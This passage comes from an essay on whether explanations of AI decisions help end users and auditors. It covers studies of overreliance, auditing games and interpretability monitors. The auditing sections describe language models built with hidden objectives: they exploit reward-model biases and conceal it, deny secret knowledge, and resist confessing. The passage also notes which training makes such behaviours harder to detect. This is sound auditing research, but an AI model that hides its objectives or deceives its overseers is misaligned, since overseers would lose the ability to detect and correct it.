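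The researchers used the model's weights to design the odd flats, after noticing how much value the model placed on a bathroom. The same formula helped them look for a failure but did not help people who were pricing one flat after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that they tested only one kind of model, in one domain, on lay people. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a faithful explanation will help whoever reads it.

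### Explanations that make people agree

Earlier studies had found that explanations improve the decisions people make with an AI system. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, who could improve just by agreeing with it more often. In one study of fake reviews, people working with the AI were right 74.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for people alone and 87.0% for the AI alone.

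Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that LIME identified as influential or a phrase that a researcher had chosen as convincing. For the law school questions, it was a short argument that the researchers wrote themselves or adapted from a textbook. None of these explanations described what happened inside the network, and the ones produced by people did not describe the network at all.

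On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that LIME picked out reached 88%. That one-point difference was not significant, and in the other two tasks explanations also brought no significant gain over showing the AI's confidence alone.

For beer reviews and law questions, an explanation of the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right and mislead them when it was wrong. These effects can nearly cancel in the average. Suppose, hypothetically, that the AI is right about 84 of 100 reviews. If highlights raise people's accuracy on those 84 from 94% to 96%, people gain about 1.7 correct answers. If highlights also lower their accuracy on the other 16 from 60% to 50%, they lose 1.6. The total hardly changes, but people accept more of the AI's mistakes.

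The exception was book reviews, where highlights made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could already see those mistakes. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but they still had to work out the right answer, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

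People liked some of these explanations anyway. When a researcher chose the highlights in this last scheme, 70% of participants in the beer task found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. A bank that asked its loan officers whether they liked an explanation could easily mistake their approval for evidence of better decisions.

### Mistakes that are easy to see

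Explanations can make people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers, an error called overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people may do neither and accept the answer.

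Across five studies, 731 people had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some groups, it also highlighted a path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones (50 by 50 squares), where following a line is much quicker than searching the maze. When the researchers instead wrote the path out as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. When they turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, average overreliance was zero, though this figure is rough because only 15 people saw that version.

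In the fourth study, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each maze they solved correctly. In the fifth, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the explanations were easy to read and when the maze was hard.

The highlighted path works because it lets people check the answer. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, no matter how the AI found it. This AI was simulated, so it had no reasoning to reveal. A mechanistic explanation of a loan decision might show that the neighbourhood estimate lowered the score, but it would not show whether the applicant would have repaid. It could still help an applicant notice a narrower mistake, such as the bank using the wrong figure for her debts.

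### Few tests of mechanistic explanations on end users

Very little published research seems to measure whether end users rely on a model appropriately after seeing its circuits, features or attribution graphs. *ConceptViz* (2025) studied twelve computer science students who used an interactive tool to explore features from sparse autoencoders, such as one that responds to the names of superheroes. It assessed how well the tool helped them understand features and how easy it was to use, but not whether they relied on the model appropriately. All twelve had taken part in research on language models, and most already knew a good deal about sparse autoencoders. The study therefore gives little evidence of how a loan officer would interpret a feature, or whether knowing about one would help her spot a wrong answer.

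Three other recent user studies test the kinds of explanation people already encounter, rather than accounts of a model's internal mechanism. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a think-aloud study of people using ChatGPT, followed by an experiment on the explanations, sources and inconsistencies in its answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged an AI's answers to eight science and maths problems, with one of several kinds of explanation or none, and lost 25 cents for each wrong judgement. Sun's thesis includes a study of how evidence and written explanations help people check an AI's verdicts on factual claims.

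User studies offer better ways to measure trust than asking people how much they have. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes an experiment in which lay people assess an AI's classifications of skin lesions. The researchers compare each person's trust with how well the AI did on the cases that person saw. They also pay a bonus for estimating the AI's quality accurately, so participants gain nothing by overstating their trust.

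A study of mechanistic explanations could use the same measure and also test whether the trust is warranted. Researchers would take a sound lending network and a copy with a planted fault, explain both by the same method, and show each explanation to a different group. If the two groups trusted their networks equally, the explanations would not have given them warranted trust, even if both groups found the explanations clear.

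### Auditing games

Auditors have more time and access than end users, and researchers test them differently. In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask people or AI agents to find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual measure, uplift, which is how much better the auditor does with a tool than without it. If an auditor finds the hidden behaviour in 40% of models without a tool and 55% with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

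*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game in which Anthropic asked four teams of people to find a language model's hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, while the team that could only question the model did not. Sparse autoencoders were among the methods that worked, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so their success does not show how much the internal methods added. A game with four teams and one model is also too small to measure a success rate. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a replica of the model for other researchers to test their methods on (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing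 Game Model Organism*, 2025).

A model's activations may reveal information that the model conceals in its answers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model with secret knowledge of the user's gender is asked about it and replies that it has no information. During this reply, its activations carry strong signals of "female". Such signals are to be expected because a model has to represent a secret internally to use it. An auditor who already suspects a secret about gender would find the signal quickly, but one who has no idea what the secret is must pick it out from everything else the activations represent.

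### Looking inside or asking questions

An internal method is worth using only if it reveals something that questioning the model does not. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 language models built for the purpose. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country, and does not disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools.

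The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, and needed no access to its activations. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and models that were better trained not to confess were harder still to audit.

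*Pando* (2026) raises another problem with such comparisons. Suppose an auditor asks a lending chatbot about 50 invented applicants, examines its internal features and reports that it penalises certain postcodes. Her finding may seem to come from the features when the 50 replies alone would have been enough. *Pando* therefore gives every method the same record of questions and answers. It also varies whether the model explains its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and scores each method by how well it predicts the model's behaviour.

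When the models explained themselves truthfully, prompting them worked at least as well as any method that examined their internals. Access to the internals helped only when a method isolated the features that mattered for the decision, and most methods did not.

These results suggest that auditors should usually start by questioning the model. Internal methods are most valuable when the model's description of itself is false or missing. An auditor rarely knows in advance whether that is the case, so she could use both approaches and look for disagreement. If a chatbot's answer is that it ignores postcodes, but its activations suggest that it uses them, she can change the postcodes on some applications and check whether its decisions change.

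Success on planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* notes that researchers plant the behaviours by training a model further on a narrow set of examples, that results can vary a good deal with the details of this training, and that nobody knows whether the uplift transfers.

Besides a detection rate, auditors need to know how often a method raises a false alarm, and they cannot learn this from models that all contain a planted behaviour. Suppose a method detects 80% of faulty models but also reports a fault in 20% of sound ones. If an auditor starts out 30% sure that a model is faulty and the method reports a fault, the probability rises to

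0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

More than a third of such reports would be wrong. To estimate this rate, researchers have to include sound models in the auditing game without telling the auditors which models are sound.

### Useful tools or full understanding

Researchers disagree about whether these comparisons are the right way to judge their field. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed that researchers judge methods by how useful they are on concrete tasks. Barez and colleagues call this approach pragmatic interpretability and contrast it with ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely.

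The pragmatic standard gives a clear result because it tests methods on a concrete task. By this standard, SHIFT, which removed gender features from a profession classifier, succeeded. Most of the internal methods in *Pando* did badly, though some of them may describe real features of the model. Unlike a faithfulness score, the standard also requires comparing a method with alternatives that need fewer resources.

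The case for pursuing full understanding is that researchers can test tools only on problems they have already thought of. If they keep the tools that are best at finding loyalties planted in a model, they may discard a tool that would have found a flaw nobody thought to plant. A partial explanation also cannot rule out a flaw, so someone who wants to know that a model has no hidden objective would need something much closer to a full account.

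Nobody has come close to producing such an account of a large language model, and an auditor who has to report next month cannot wait for one. The pragmatic standard is the better guide to which tools she should use. It is less useful for deciding what research to fund, because a method that is useless today may lead to one that works. But ambitious researchers also need a way to distinguish progress from a convincing story, and they could do so by testing a method on tasks they did not design it for.

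Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. They also propose a framework for evaluating explanations, which the University of Oxford says covers how accurately an explanation identifies the processes behind a behaviour, how completely it explains them, how consistent the findings are, whether tests can verify them, and how easily people can understand them. An explanation could do well in all five areas and still not improve anyone's decisions. The formula for flat prices was accurate and complete, and it was easy to understand because it used only two facts, but people who saw it still missed the model's mistake.

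### Monitoring AI in a bank

Banks have an interest in these methods because they have to manage the risks of the models they use. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) introduces a podcast for the trade publication Risk.net in which two quantitative analysts from Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. The podcast is not evidence that the bank relies on the method for live decisions, and public evidence of such use in any regulated industry is hard to find.

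A bank could judge a monitor by its results, as the pragmatic approach recommends. Suppose a monitor reads a lending model's activations and raises an alarm when a decision seems to depend on ethnicity. Of 10,000 decisions, 10 actually depend on it. If the monitor catches 9 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the staff receive about 109 alarms, 9 of them correct. That could help the staff a great deal, since they would check about 109 decisions instead of 10,000.

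The benefit depends on what the staff do with the alarms. If each alarm comes with a persuasive explanation, they may accept the false ones too readily, as people accepted the AI's wrong answers about beer reviews. If about 100 of every 109 alarms are false, they may also start to dismiss them all. The bank would therefore have to measure the decisions its staff make with the monitor, as well as the monitor's accuracy.
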